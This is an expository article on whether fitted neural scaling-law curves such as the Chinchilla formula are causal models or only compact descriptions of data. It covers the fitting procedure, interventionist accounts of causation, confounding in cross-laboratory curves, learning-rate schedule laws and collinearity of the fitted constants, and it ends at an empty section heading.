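# Whether fitted scaling-law curves are causal models or only compact descriptions of known data

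## How a scaling-law curve is fitted

In machine learning, a scaling law is a short formula that relates a trained neural network's prediction error to the number of adjustable weights it has and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers estimate the formula's constants from networks they have already trained, most of them small. They then use the formula to predict the error of a network that would be too expensive to train without first estimating how well it would perform.

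Fitting curves to predict a model's performance is older than large language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes et al., 1993) proposed a way to predict whether a classifier would suit a task without training it on the whole database. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found that error fell in the same regular way with more data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) combined network size and data size in one formula. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) fitted such curves to language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) introduced the formula that most people now use, and its advice on how to spend a computing budget contradicted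 Kaplan's.

### Loss, size, data and compute

Given a stretch of text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A scaling law uses the average loss, measured in nats, over text the model has not trained on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that spread its probability evenly across the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

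Loss depends on the text and on how the text is cut into tokens, so losses from different set-ups are not directly comparable. Loss is also an average, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that while it falls steadily, accuracy on a particular task may rise, stall or even drop.

In a scaling law, N is the number of parameters, which are the network's weights. The numbers produced by the fit are called "constants" here to distinguish them from these parameters. D is the number of training tokens, and C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, which can be estimated from N and D. When a token passes through the network, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many. This makes about 6N operations per token,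 so C ≈ 6ND for the whole run. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count for six networks between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the ratio of the two stayed between 0.99 and 1.10.

Comparing two curves requires checking how each study counted N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors), whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The difference is small for large networks.

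### Power laws and straight lines

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan's formula for network size is an example:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the network grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = 0.076 log N_c − 0.076 log N. This equation describes a line with slope −0.076, so the power law looks straight on log-log axes, where equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by equal factors.

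The line cannot stay straight indefinitely, because text cannot be predicted perfectly and the loss must level off above zero. Kaplan and colleagues accepted this, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Later researchers added a constant, E, to the formula, giving L = E + (N_c / N)^α. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives better fit as the reason. Only the reducible loss, L − E, then falls on a straight line, so researchers must choose a value for E before they can plot it.

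A line that looks straight on a log-log plot is rather weak evidence of a power law. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, found that many claims of power laws in deep learning were based on looking at plots, without running statistical tests or comparing other formulas. It rated the power law as only "a good candidate".

A training curve plots a single network's loss against the steps of its training, whereas a scaling curve is fitted to the final losses of many networks, with one point for each run. The loss halfway through a long run differs from the loss at the end of a short one because engineers shrink the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on a schedule set to the planned length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss early in a run scheduled for 130 billion tokens overstates the loss the same network would have reached on a schedule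 that ended there. Practice varies, however. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) gathered losses from 485 published models and found that including intermediate checkpoints made predictions considerably better, provided that roughly the first tenth of each run was discarded.

### The Chinchilla form

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they trained on the strength of their analysis:

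L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The curve has five constants: E, A, B, α and β. If N stays fixed while D grows, only the B/D^β term shrinks, and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. If D stays fixed while N grows, the loss approaches E + B/D^β.

Most users give each term a meaning. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from limited model size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the added loss from limited data, since training takes a finite number of steps over a finite sample.

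Hoffmann and colleagues support this reading with a decomposition. Let f* be the ideal predictor, f_N the best network that N parameters allow, and f the network that training actually produces. Then

L(f) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f) − L(f_N)]

This is true of any network, because the added terms cancel. The substantive step is the next one, which assumes that the first bracket is a power of N alone and the second a power of D alone. The second bracket involves a network of size N, but Hoffmann and colleagues dropped N from it on the theoretical grounds that the speed of convergence should not depend on the number of dimensions. The theory they cited also suggested exponents of about 0.5 for both size (in two-layer networks) and data (as a limiting rate), but their fit gave 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

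Theory suggested the shape of the formula, but the formula was not derived from it, and the meanings of the terms are an interpretation. Each run yields only a total loss, which the fit divides among the three parts in whatever way makes the formula match best. Choshen and colleagues use the same formula but describe E more modestly, as a baseline for the general performance of a family of models, which doesn't change any of the predictions.

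### The fitting procedure

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the method of Hoffmann and colleagues the standard approach in the literature. It begins with a ladder, a set of smaller runs that share an architecture, a body of training text and a recipe, but differ in N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they trained each network size for four different lengths, the longest sixteen times the shortest. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, and varied the network size within each. The ladder therefore covers an area of N and D rather than a single path. That area, together with the recipe, is the fitted range, and any prediction outside it is an extrapolation.

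The next step is to record the final loss of every run, which gives a list of triples (N, D, L). Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss instead of measuring loss on held-out data. This was valid in their case because they had more text than any run used, so the loss on each token was computed before the network had trained on it.

Then comes the fit proper. For any trial set of constants, the formula gives a predicted loss for each run, and the residual is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured one. Working in logarithms means that a miss of one per cent counts equally at a loss of 2 and at a loss of 5. The residuals, written z, go into a Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of small misses and only in proportion to large ones:

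- z²/2 where |z| is at most δ
- δ(|z| − δ/2) where |z| is greater than δ

The Huber loss measures how badly the formula fits the runs, not how badly a network predicts text. Hoffmann and colleagues set its parameter δ to 0.001, so a run that the formula misses by 5 per cent adds about a hundred times as much to the total as a run it misses by 0.1 per cent. Under ordinary least squares, it would add 2,500 times as much. This keeps a few odd runs from distorting the whole curve. Larger values of δ made the formula follow the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly. Choshen and colleagues used squared errors instead.

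A computer searches for the constants that minimise the total penalty, usually with L-BFGS, a local optimiser. L-BFGS starts from a given set of values and adjusts them until no small change lowers the penalty further. The penalty has several local minima, so the optimiser may stop at one that is not the lowest. Running it from many starting points reduces this risk. Hoffmann and colleagues tried five starting values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, which makes 4,500 combinations, and kept the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei stress that this does not guarantee the best possible fit. The procedure also returns only one set of constants and does not show how many others would fit nearly as well.

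The last step is to predict the performance of a larger network by putting its planned N and D into the formula. The calculation also works in reverse. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), which extends the work of Hestness and colleagues, solves for the amount of data needed to reach a desired error rate.

### A worked prediction

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had N = 70 billion parameters and D = 1.4 trillion training tokens.

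| Term | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | E | 1.69 |
| Limited model size | 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,870 | 0.08 |
| Limited data | 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,520 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | sum of the three | 1.94 |

A loss of 1.94 is about equivalent to choosing each next token from seven equally likely candidates. The prediction is an extrapolation, because Chinchilla has roughly four times as many parameters as the largest network in the ladder and trained on nearly three times as many tokens as the longest run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants, so the table shows how the arithmetic works but does not give the best current estimate.

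The same arithmetic can compare two ways of using a given amount of compute. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about as much compute as Chinchilla. Its size term is smaller, at 0.05, but its data term is larger, at 0.25, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.99, higher than Chinchilla's. For that amount of compute, these constants therefore favor a smaller network trained on more tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it as the way to get the lowest training loss from a fixed amount of training compute.

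That comparison relies on more than the runs in the ladder can show by themselves. It assumes that a developer can change N and D and use the formula to predict the resulting loss. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Five numbers reproduce hundreds of measured losses, and the question is what that implies about runs nobody has yet made and about how training produces the loss.

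## Deciding which claim the curve is asked to support

Someone who presents a fitted curve may be making any of four claims. A descriptive claim is only that the formula matches the losses of the finished runs in the ladder. A predictive claim is that the formula will also match new runs of the same kind. An interventional claim is that if an engineer set N, D or some other input to a different value, the loss would change by the amount the formula gives. A mechanistic claim is that the terms of the formula correspond to parts of the process that produces the loss.

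| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The Chinchilla form matches these 240 runs to within about 0.01 nats | The residuals of the fit |
| Prediction | The next run on this recipe, with 2 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, will end near 2.41 nats | New runs on the same recipe that played no part in the fit |
| Intervention | Doubling N from 1 to 2 billion, and changing nothing else, would lower the loss by 0.07 nats | Runs in which someone changed that input and left the others alone |
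| Mechanism | The size term shrinks as N^−0.34 because of some measurable property of text or of networks | A derivation of the loss from quantities measured without using the loss curve |

A claim can be true while the ones below it in the table are false. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm. People can also know that an intervention works without knowing its mechanism. Doctors had used aspirin to lower fevers for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out in the 1970s how it acts.

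### Predicting, explaining and intervening

Statisticians were arguing about prediction and explanation well before anyone fitted a curve to language models. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures in his field. Some statisticians assume that a particular random process generated the data and estimate that process, while others treat the process as unknown and model the data with algorithms. He thought that statisticians had relied almost entirely on assumed processes and had drawn questionable conclusions as a result.

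The Chinchilla formula can be read as a causal model or as a compact description. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote it as a sum of terms that each have a meaning, as someone who assumes a generating process would. A team using it to plan a training run doesn't need those meanings, and would lose nothing by switching to a formula with a smaller error on large runs.

The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) summarises a related distinction from Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). In explanatory modelling, the researcher turns a theory into statistical hypotheses, tests them on data, and uses the result to draw a conclusion about the theory. A predictive model can be any method that produces predictions. It should have a small error on new runs, but a small error is weaker support for an explanation, particularly when the researcher chose the formula because it fitted.

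The most useful account here of what would make a curve causal comes from philosophers who define causes through manipulation. On such theories, causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed had its conditions been different. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give a compact version of the test: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. The test doesn't require knowing how X brings about the change.

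Millière and Buckner describe a mechanistic explanation as an account of the component parts, how they interact, and how their organisation lets them produce the phenomenon. They contrast this with models that only redescribe the phenomenon. They are writing about the inside of trained networks, but the contrast also applies to scaling laws.

In a sense, engineers already know the mechanism, since they write the training code and can inspect every weight. Running the code with a larger N does produce the right loss, but that means doing the large training run itself. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that a complete mathematical description of a trained network, as one huge composite function, would be useless for explaining what the network does in a given case. A mechanistic claim about scaling needs an account at some intermediate level, with few enough parts that a person can calculate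 the loss from them.

People on the forum LessWrong call a model of this sort "gears-level", a term introduced there by Valentine. John Wentworth later contrasted such models with black-box ones, which relate inputs to outputs and leave out whatever lies between. One of Valentine's tests is to imagine forgetting the value of one variable and ask whether you could work it out from the rest of the model. If a gear is missing from a clock, you can work out its number of teeth from the other gears and the speed of the hands. But if you forget the value of α in the Chinchilla form, you can't work it out from E, A, B and β, and you have to fit the curve to the runs again.

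### How a close fit can carry no mechanism

The argument that a fit may reproduce the data and still encode no mechanism has four premises.

1. The fitting procedure receives N, D and the final loss of each run, and nothing about how training arrived at that loss.
2. Over the fitted range, several different processes could produce the same losses to within the scatter of the runs.
3. The procedure would therefore return the same constants whichever of those processes was at work.
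4. A result that would be the same under every one of those processes is not evidence for any one of them over the rest.

A close fit therefore does not show that the formula encodes the mechanism. The same argument applies to a formula fitted to a training curve, where the input is a list of steps and losses instead of a list of runs.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) illustrate it directly in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, though for a different purpose. Their own formula for loss explicitly includes the learning rate. They drew 1,000 random sets of constants for this formula, used each set to generate final losses for runs of 5,000 to 60,000 steps, and fitted the data part of the Chinchilla form to those artificial losses. On average the fit accounted for 97 per cent of the variance under one common learning-rate schedule and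 98 per cent under another, although the spread was wide enough that some sets must have fitted noticeably worse. Tissue and colleagues concluded that their formula generalises the Chinchilla form. The experiment also shows that the Chinchilla form can closely fit losses generated by a different rule.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed reasons why loss should fall as a power law, including the geometry of the data and the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. If each of these can yield a power law, observing a power law in real data is not enough to choose between them.

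A close fit over a wide range is still evidence against some mechanisms, even though it doesn't show which of the remaining ones is correct. A straight line over several factors of ten rules out many processes, such as any in which the reducible loss falls exponentially with N.

### What a short description is worth

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a formula summarises, by counting the bits needed to send the data. In an invented example, a ladder has 240 runs, with losses that lie within a range of 2 nats and are recorded to the nearest 0.001. Each loss is then one of 2,000 possible values and takes log₂ 2,000 ≈ 10.97 bits to send, so the whole list takes about 2,630 bits.

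The alternative is to send the five fitted constants and then, for each run, only the residual. Allow 16 bits for each constant, or 80 in all. If the residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the average cost of sending one to the nearest 0.001 is

log₂( (0.01 / 0.001) × √(2πe) ) ≈ 5.37 bits

For 240 runs that is about 1,290 bits, and the constants bring the total to about 1,370. This assumes the receiver already knows the formula and the N and D of every run. The formula saves about 1,260 bits, nearly half.

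Losses scattered at random over the range would not compress this much, so the formula does capture a regularity in the ladder. A run 300 times larger than the largest in the ladder might end at a loss of 1.9 nats or 2.2. Either result would leave the 240 recorded losses unchanged, and their description would still take 1,370 bits.

Short descriptions tend to predict new runs well inside the fitted range, where five constants leave little room to memorise the noise in 240 losses. Predicting the much larger run also requires assuming that the regularity continues. A rival description could add a clause saying that the loss stops falling at ten times the largest run in the ladder. The clause might add 50 bits to the description, and the formula would match the known runs equally well. Preferring the version without the clause is usually sensible, but that preference comes from a general expectation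 that nothing new will happen at that scale, and none of the 240 runs bears on that expectation.

### Experimenters set N and D themselves

Defenders of scaling laws can fairly object that the argument so far has treated the ladder as observational data, when it comes from experiments. Experimenters choose how large each network will be and how many tokens it will train on, and they hold the rest of the recipe as steady as they can. That makes the ladder a series of interventions in exactly the sense that Millière and Buckner define. We don't have to worry that a hidden third factor made certain networks both large and accurate, because the experimenter chose their size.

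The curve through such a ladder therefore does more than record correlations. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion reduces the size term from 0.354 to 0.280, so the formula predicts that loss will fall by about 0.07 nats. Because the terms add, it predicts the same fall whether D is 10 billion tokens or 400 billion. Both predictions are about the effect of an intervention, and anyone with the equipment can test them. Within the ladder, the curve is causal at a coarse grain even though it gives no mechanism, like the dose-response curve of a drug whose action nobody understands.

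This is a good reply to the charge that scaling laws are only correlations, but it applies only to what the experimenters changed. A network can gain parameters through wider layers or more layers, so the measured effect of "doubling N" is the effect of doubling it the way it was doubled in the model ladder. D is harder to interpret because when Hoffmann and colleagues lengthened a run, they also stretched its learning-rate schedule to match. The D term therefore gives the combined effect of both changes. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, point out that such a fit does not carry over well to other schedules.

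Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is model size and D is the amount of data. No one can change C while N and D stay fixed, so by the strict definition compute is not a separate cause of loss. A curve of loss against compute gives the effect of increasing compute and dividing the increase between size and data by a certain rule. Under a different rule, the same increase in compute would reduce loss by a different amount.

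### Inputs that the ladder never varied

The interventionist reply applies only to the inputs that experimenters varied. A typical ladder of runs uses the same training text, optimiser and architecture throughout, so it contains no information about the effect of changing them.

Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, governments predicted the effects of new policies using models built on relations estimated from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people would change their behaviour in response to a new policy, so the relations estimated under the old one would no longer hold. The comparison is imperfect, because a neural network does not form expectations about its developers, but a constant estimated under one set of conditions may still hold only under those conditions. The values of α and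 β come from runs on one mixture of text with one optimiser, and those runs give a team that changes either no grounds for assuming that the old values still apply.

Dependences differ in how well they survive changes in background conditions, a property Woodward calls invariance. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, an article on a philosophy blog, introduces the idea with a society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. In that society dark skin leads to illiteracy. The dependence is real, but it would disappear if the society changed. Other dependences survive almost any change of background. A scaling curve lies somewhere between these extremes, and the only way to find out where is to change the background conditions and test whether the curve still holds.

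*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that produce text by repeatedly cleaning up a corrupted passage instead of adding one token after another. To save compute, the researchers fitted the scaling curve to runs without annealing, the lowering of the learning rate towards the end of a run. They then measured what annealing would have changed. For a fixed number of tokens, they compared runs with and without annealing across a range of learning rates at each batch size (the amount of text processed per step), and they also tracked the effect of annealing through a single run. Annealing improved the loss by a consistent 2.45 per cent, give or take 0.14, and hardly changed the best learning rate or batch size. They concluded that one can fit the curve without annealing and multiply it by a constant afterwards.

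For those models, that is a sound way to extend a curve to an input outside the ladder. Using the same constant for other models would be risky. Tissue and colleagues similarly compared ordinary language models trained at a constant learning rate with ones whose rate was lowered to zero over the last tenth of training. The drop in loss from annealing grew with network size and the number of steps. A steady percentage would imply the opposite, since the drop in nats would shrink as the loss fell. Both results may be right for the models they came from, in which case the effect of annealing also depends on the background.

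### Curves through models from different laboratories

The interventionist reply fails altogether for another common kind of curve. An analyst collects published models from many developers, plots their performance against their training compute, and draws a line through the points, rather than training a ladder of models. The reply fails because the analyst set none of the variables, and each developer chose the compute and the recipe together.

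In an invented example, three laboratories release models in successive years, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Using ten times the compute with the same training recipe lowers the error rate on a test by 5 percentage points, and each year's better recipe lowers it by another 5 at equal compute. The three models have error rates of 50, 40 and 30 per cent, so a line fitted to them falls by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that extends the line would expect 20 per cent from running the newest recipe with ten times the compute, but it would get 25, because half of each 10-point drop came from better recipes.

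This is confounding. Scale and methods improved together, so the slope of the line combines their effects and overstates the effect of scale. The bias can also understate it, if newer models reach the same performance with less compute. If laboratories keep improving their methods and raising their compute at the same pace, the line in the example will still correctly forecast next year's release at 20 per cent, but it is wrong by a factor of two about what more compute alone would achieve.

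Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, met this difficulty when they set out to build scaling laws from public models. They note that compute efficiency varies widely between model families, a family being a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes on one recipe. In the standard approach, each family f has its own line:

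log(error) ≈ β_f · log(C) + α_f

Both constants have the subscript f because they differ between families. A prediction from one family's line is valid only for that family's scaling strategy. Most public families have just three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit.

Ruan and colleagues therefore stopped using compute as the common axis. They took the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on a range of standard tests, and found three underlying dimensions that accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. The largest alone accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Within a family, a model's position on the largest dimension rose linearly with the logarithm of its compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the same compute led to different positions in different families. Ruan and colleagues then used these dimensions to predict harder abilities. They report that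 they could predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

That is impressive as prediction, and it avoids the confounded slope by not estimating the effect of compute across families. It also gives up the claim about interventions, because a developer can set N and D but can't directly set a model's position on a dimension computed from its test scores.

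### Formulas that predict new learning-rate schedules

The hardest case to classify is a group of formulas that predict how changing the learning-rate schedule will affect the loss. They were fitted to data without being derived from theory, yet they correctly predict the effects of interventions that were not in the data.

Tissue and colleagues proposed this formula for the loss at any step of a run:

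L = E + A/S₁^α − K·S₂

The letters E, A and α play roles like those in the Chinchilla form but take different values, and K is one more constant. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which serves as a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S₂ gives credit for reductions in the learning rate, and the credit builds up gradually. A reduction of size Δ made j steps ago contributes

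Δ · (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^j)

with λ set to 0.999, so that about two thirds of the credit arrives within 1,000 steps. Tissue and colleagues reached this form by observation. They noticed that the learning rate and the loss trace similar shapes, and that the loss turns a little later than the learning rate does, which reminded them of a ball that keeps rolling after a slope ends.

To test the formula, they trained a 594-million-parameter network for 20,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a cosine schedule, in which the rate declines smoothly to zero. Fitting the formula to these two training curves gave E = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and K = 0.411. With the same constants, they predicted the full training curves of 60,000-step runs on schedules not used in the fit. One of these schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither of the original runs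 had done. The mean error was about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 0.005 nats.

Tissue and colleagues also used the formula to make a prediction that contradicted a published result. Hägele and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that lowering the learning rate at the end of a run with a schedule called 1-sqrt works better than a cosine-shaped decline, however long the lowering lasts. The formula predicted that the cosine shape would do better when the lowering takes up half the run. When Tissue and colleagues trained the networks, the cosine shape did better at 50 per cent and 1-sqrt did better at 10 per cent. This is strong evidence for an interventional claim, since the prediction could easily have been wrong.

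Luo and colleagues kept the overall plan and changed the credit for reductions. They trained networks on schedules with a single sudden drop in the learning rate and measured how the benefit accumulated afterwards. An exponential approach, which is what powers of λ produce, did not match the slow continuing gains late in the run, whereas a power law did. Their "multi-power law" is

L = E + A/(S₁ + S_W)^α − B · Σ Δ_k · [1 − (1 + K·S_k/η_k^γ)^−β]

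Here S_W is the sum of learning rates during the warm-up at the start of training, and S₁ includes only the steps after warm-up. Δ_k is the reduction in learning rate at step k, η_k is the learning rate just after that reduction, and S_k is the sum of learning rates since. The seven constants to fit are E, A, B, K, α, β and γ.

Luo and colleagues fitted the constants for networks of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters to three runs of at most 24,000 steps, then tested the result on other schedules, including runs of 72,000 steps. R² on the unseen curves was between 0.997 and 0.998. For the largest network, the average error was 0.0053 nats, compared with 0.0071 for the formula of Tissue and colleagues. Repeating a run with a different random seed changes the loss by about 0.001, which sets a lower limit on any such error.

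On ordinary schedules, the average errors of the two formulas differ by no more than 0.003 nats at any of the three sizes. The formulas give different results when used to search for the best possible schedule. Luo and colleagues prove that minimising the formula of Tissue and colleagues leads to a "collapsed" schedule. This happens because S₂ keeps accumulating credit for a learning-rate reduction with every later step, whatever the learning rate is during those steps. With the constants above and a run of 20,000 steps, the formula's optimum is to stay at the peak rate for about 17,500 steps, then drop straight to zero for the rest. The formula predicts that the loss will fall by about 0.075 nats over those last 2,500 steps, but it cannot fall, because the weights do not change at a learning rate of zero.

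In the multi-power law, the credit for reducing the learning rate grows with the sum of the learning rates since the reduction, so a stretch at a rate of zero adds nothing (provided γ is below 1). When Luo and colleagues optimised the learning rate at every step to minimise the predicted loss, they got a schedule that stays at the peak and then declines smoothly almost to zero. Networks trained on it finished with a loss more than 0.02 nats lower than those trained on a cosine schedule, about twenty times the variation between seeds. The schedule also beat tuned versions of the hold-then-decline schedules that many laboratories use, none of which were in the fitted data.

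By Woodward's standard, the multi-power law is causal with respect to the learning rate over a wide range of schedules, but it doesn't come from a mechanism. Luo and colleagues chose its shape by trying alternatives, and ignored some dependences because they looked small or erratic. They derive a similar formula for a much simpler system, a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, by assuming that the curvature and the noise follow power laws. The derived formula lacks the dependence on the current learning rate, η_k, that the fitted one needs. They suspect that in real networks a change in the learning rate also alters the local shape of the loss surface, which a quadratic cannot represent.

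The limits on unvaried inputs apply here too. Tissue and colleagues state their basic formula for a given dataset, network size, batch size and peak learning rate. Luo and colleagues found that the form of their own formula still fitted at other batch sizes, but with different constants, and that accuracy declined somewhat as the peak rate rose. A form that still fits under new conditions is useful to someone who can refit it there, but it can't be used to predict the new constants.

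### Early laws or mere trends

The dispute over whether these curves deserve to be called laws is partly about how much to expect from a regularity without a theory. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to those of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm, which people found by measurement and only later explained with deeper principles. They acknowledge that such principles are still missing here. Nobody knows why test loss falls as a power law, and no framework can reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture. But they think that anything so predictable probably has a simple explanation, and that the conditions for finding it are unusually good, because researchers can measure every weight and gradient in a network and repeat any experiment they can afford.

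The historical comparison is reasonable but selective, since a list of famous laws contains only the regularities that survived. The Titius–Bode law, a simple eighteenth-century rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, fitted the planets then known. It also fitted Uranus, discovered in 1781, to within about 2 per cent. But it put the next planet at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Neptune is at 30.1. No accepted theory has ever explained the rule. When Uranus was discovered, it would have been hard to tell whether the rule would survive.

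Even the laws that survived have limits. Hooke's law fails when a spring stretches too far, and it took a theory of materials to work out where. Simon and colleagues accept that laws have limits, and want any theory of learning to be explicit about where it breaks down. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe scaling laws in an idealised limit of ample parameters, data and compute, and discuss how practical shortages break the assumptions behind them. This is a problem for forecasters, because an empirical law without a theory does not show where it will stop holding.

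Sceptics call the extrapolation of scaling trends speculation, partly because a scaling law is about loss, whereas people care about what a model can do. They are right about that difference, so a forecast of abilities also needs a relation between loss and performance, supported by its own evidence.

Their other argument is that trends can stop without warning. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and levelled off in the 2000s, and nobody could have predicted the date from the earlier part of the curve. But that curve records what manufacturers decided to build over time, and they stopped raising speeds when it was no longer worthwhile. A scaling law has no time axis. It predicts the loss of a network trained with a given N and D, and it can be right even if nobody ever trains that network or there is not enough text to supply the D. The objection therefore applies most to forecasts with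 a date attached. These combine a scaling curve with an assumption about how much compute and data developers will have by then, and evidence for the curve does not support that assumption.

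## Checking whether the data fix the constants

The claim that doubling N from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.07 nats depends on two constants, A and α. Each run measures only the total loss, which the fit has to divide among three terms, one of them the size term. A constant is identified when the data restrict it to a narrow range. A formula can closely match every run's total loss even when some of its constants are barely identified, and the runs then give no support to claims that depend on those constants.

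### Two sets of constants that agree on every run

In an invented ladder, every run follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N, and both exponents equal 0.3. The Chinchilla form becomes

L = E + A/N^0.3 + B/(20N)^0.3 = E + (A + B · 20^−0.3)/N^0.3

The size term and the data term have merged, so the loss of every run on the ladder depends on A and B only through the sum ψ = A + B · 20^−0.3, which is about A + 0.407B. One analyst might report A = 400 and B = 400, and another A = 200 and B = 891. Both pairs give ψ ≈ 563, so both curves fit equally well, and training more networks at 20 tokens per parameter would not distinguish them.

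The two curves come apart as soon as the ratio changes. For a network with 1 billion parameters, they predict these reducible losses, in nats:

| Training tokens | A = 400, B = 400 | A = 200, B = 891 |
|---|---|---|
| D = 2N | 1.45 | 1.84 |
| D = 20N (the ladder) | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| D = 200N | 0.96 | 0.76 |

With the first pair of constants, ten times as much data would lower the loss by 0.16 nats, and with the second, by 0.36 nats. The two extreme pairs also fit the runs. With A = 563 and B = 0, extra data would not lower the loss at all, while with A = 0 and B = 1,383, ten times as much data would lower it by 0.56 nats.

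Statisticians call this problem collinearity. When two inputs always change together, the data cannot separate their effects. The ladder does determine ψ. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone with runs at a single ratio fit and report only L = E + ψ/N^α. That formula can forecast the loss of larger networks at the same ratio but does not cover other ratios.

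### When the exponents are close but not equal

In real fits α and β differ, so the two terms do not shrink in exact proportion. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, the data term grows relative to the size term as N^0.06 when the ratio of data to model size is fixed. If N increases a hundredfold across the runs, the terms' relative size changes by a factor of only 1.32. This small change is the only evidence in the runs about how to divide the loss between A and B.

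Kricheli and colleagues use a condition number to measure how weak this evidence is. Plotted against A and B, the total misfit forms a bowl near the best fit. The condition number is the bowl's curvature in its steepest direction divided by its curvature in its flattest, so a round bowl has a value of 1. If the value is 10,000, the bowl is a hundred times as long as it is wide, and every point along the line of its floor fits almost equally well.

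When the exponents are close, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between them, ε = α − β. On a ladder with D = kN, a small change in A changes the predicted loss in proportion to N^−α, and a small change in B changes it in proportion to N^−β, or N^−α · N^ε. For small ε, N^ε is roughly 1 + ε ln N, so the two effects differ in shape by an amount proportional to ε. The curvature along the valley is proportional to the square of that difference, so halving ε makes the condition number about four times as large.

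Kricheli and colleagues calculated condition numbers between 1,000 and 10,000 for a ladder of 14 network sizes at one ratio, using the published gap of 0.06 between the exponents. They proved that the same rate applies to three other formulas, including Kaplan's. Kaplan's exponents are further apart in the relevant sense, and the problem is milder there. The rate does not depend on network size, so training larger networks would not remove the problem.

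The theorem describes a trend as the gap shrinks, but it is little help in judging how bad a particular ladder is. Kricheli and colleagues also compared the confidence interval for A with the one for ψ, and proved that the ratio of their widths grows at least as fast as 1/ε. At a gap of 0.06, the guaranteed minimum for that ratio is only 0.16, which is too low to be informative. They got their more alarming ratio, about 10,000, by calculating the intervals on their own set of sizes.

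### Sloppy models

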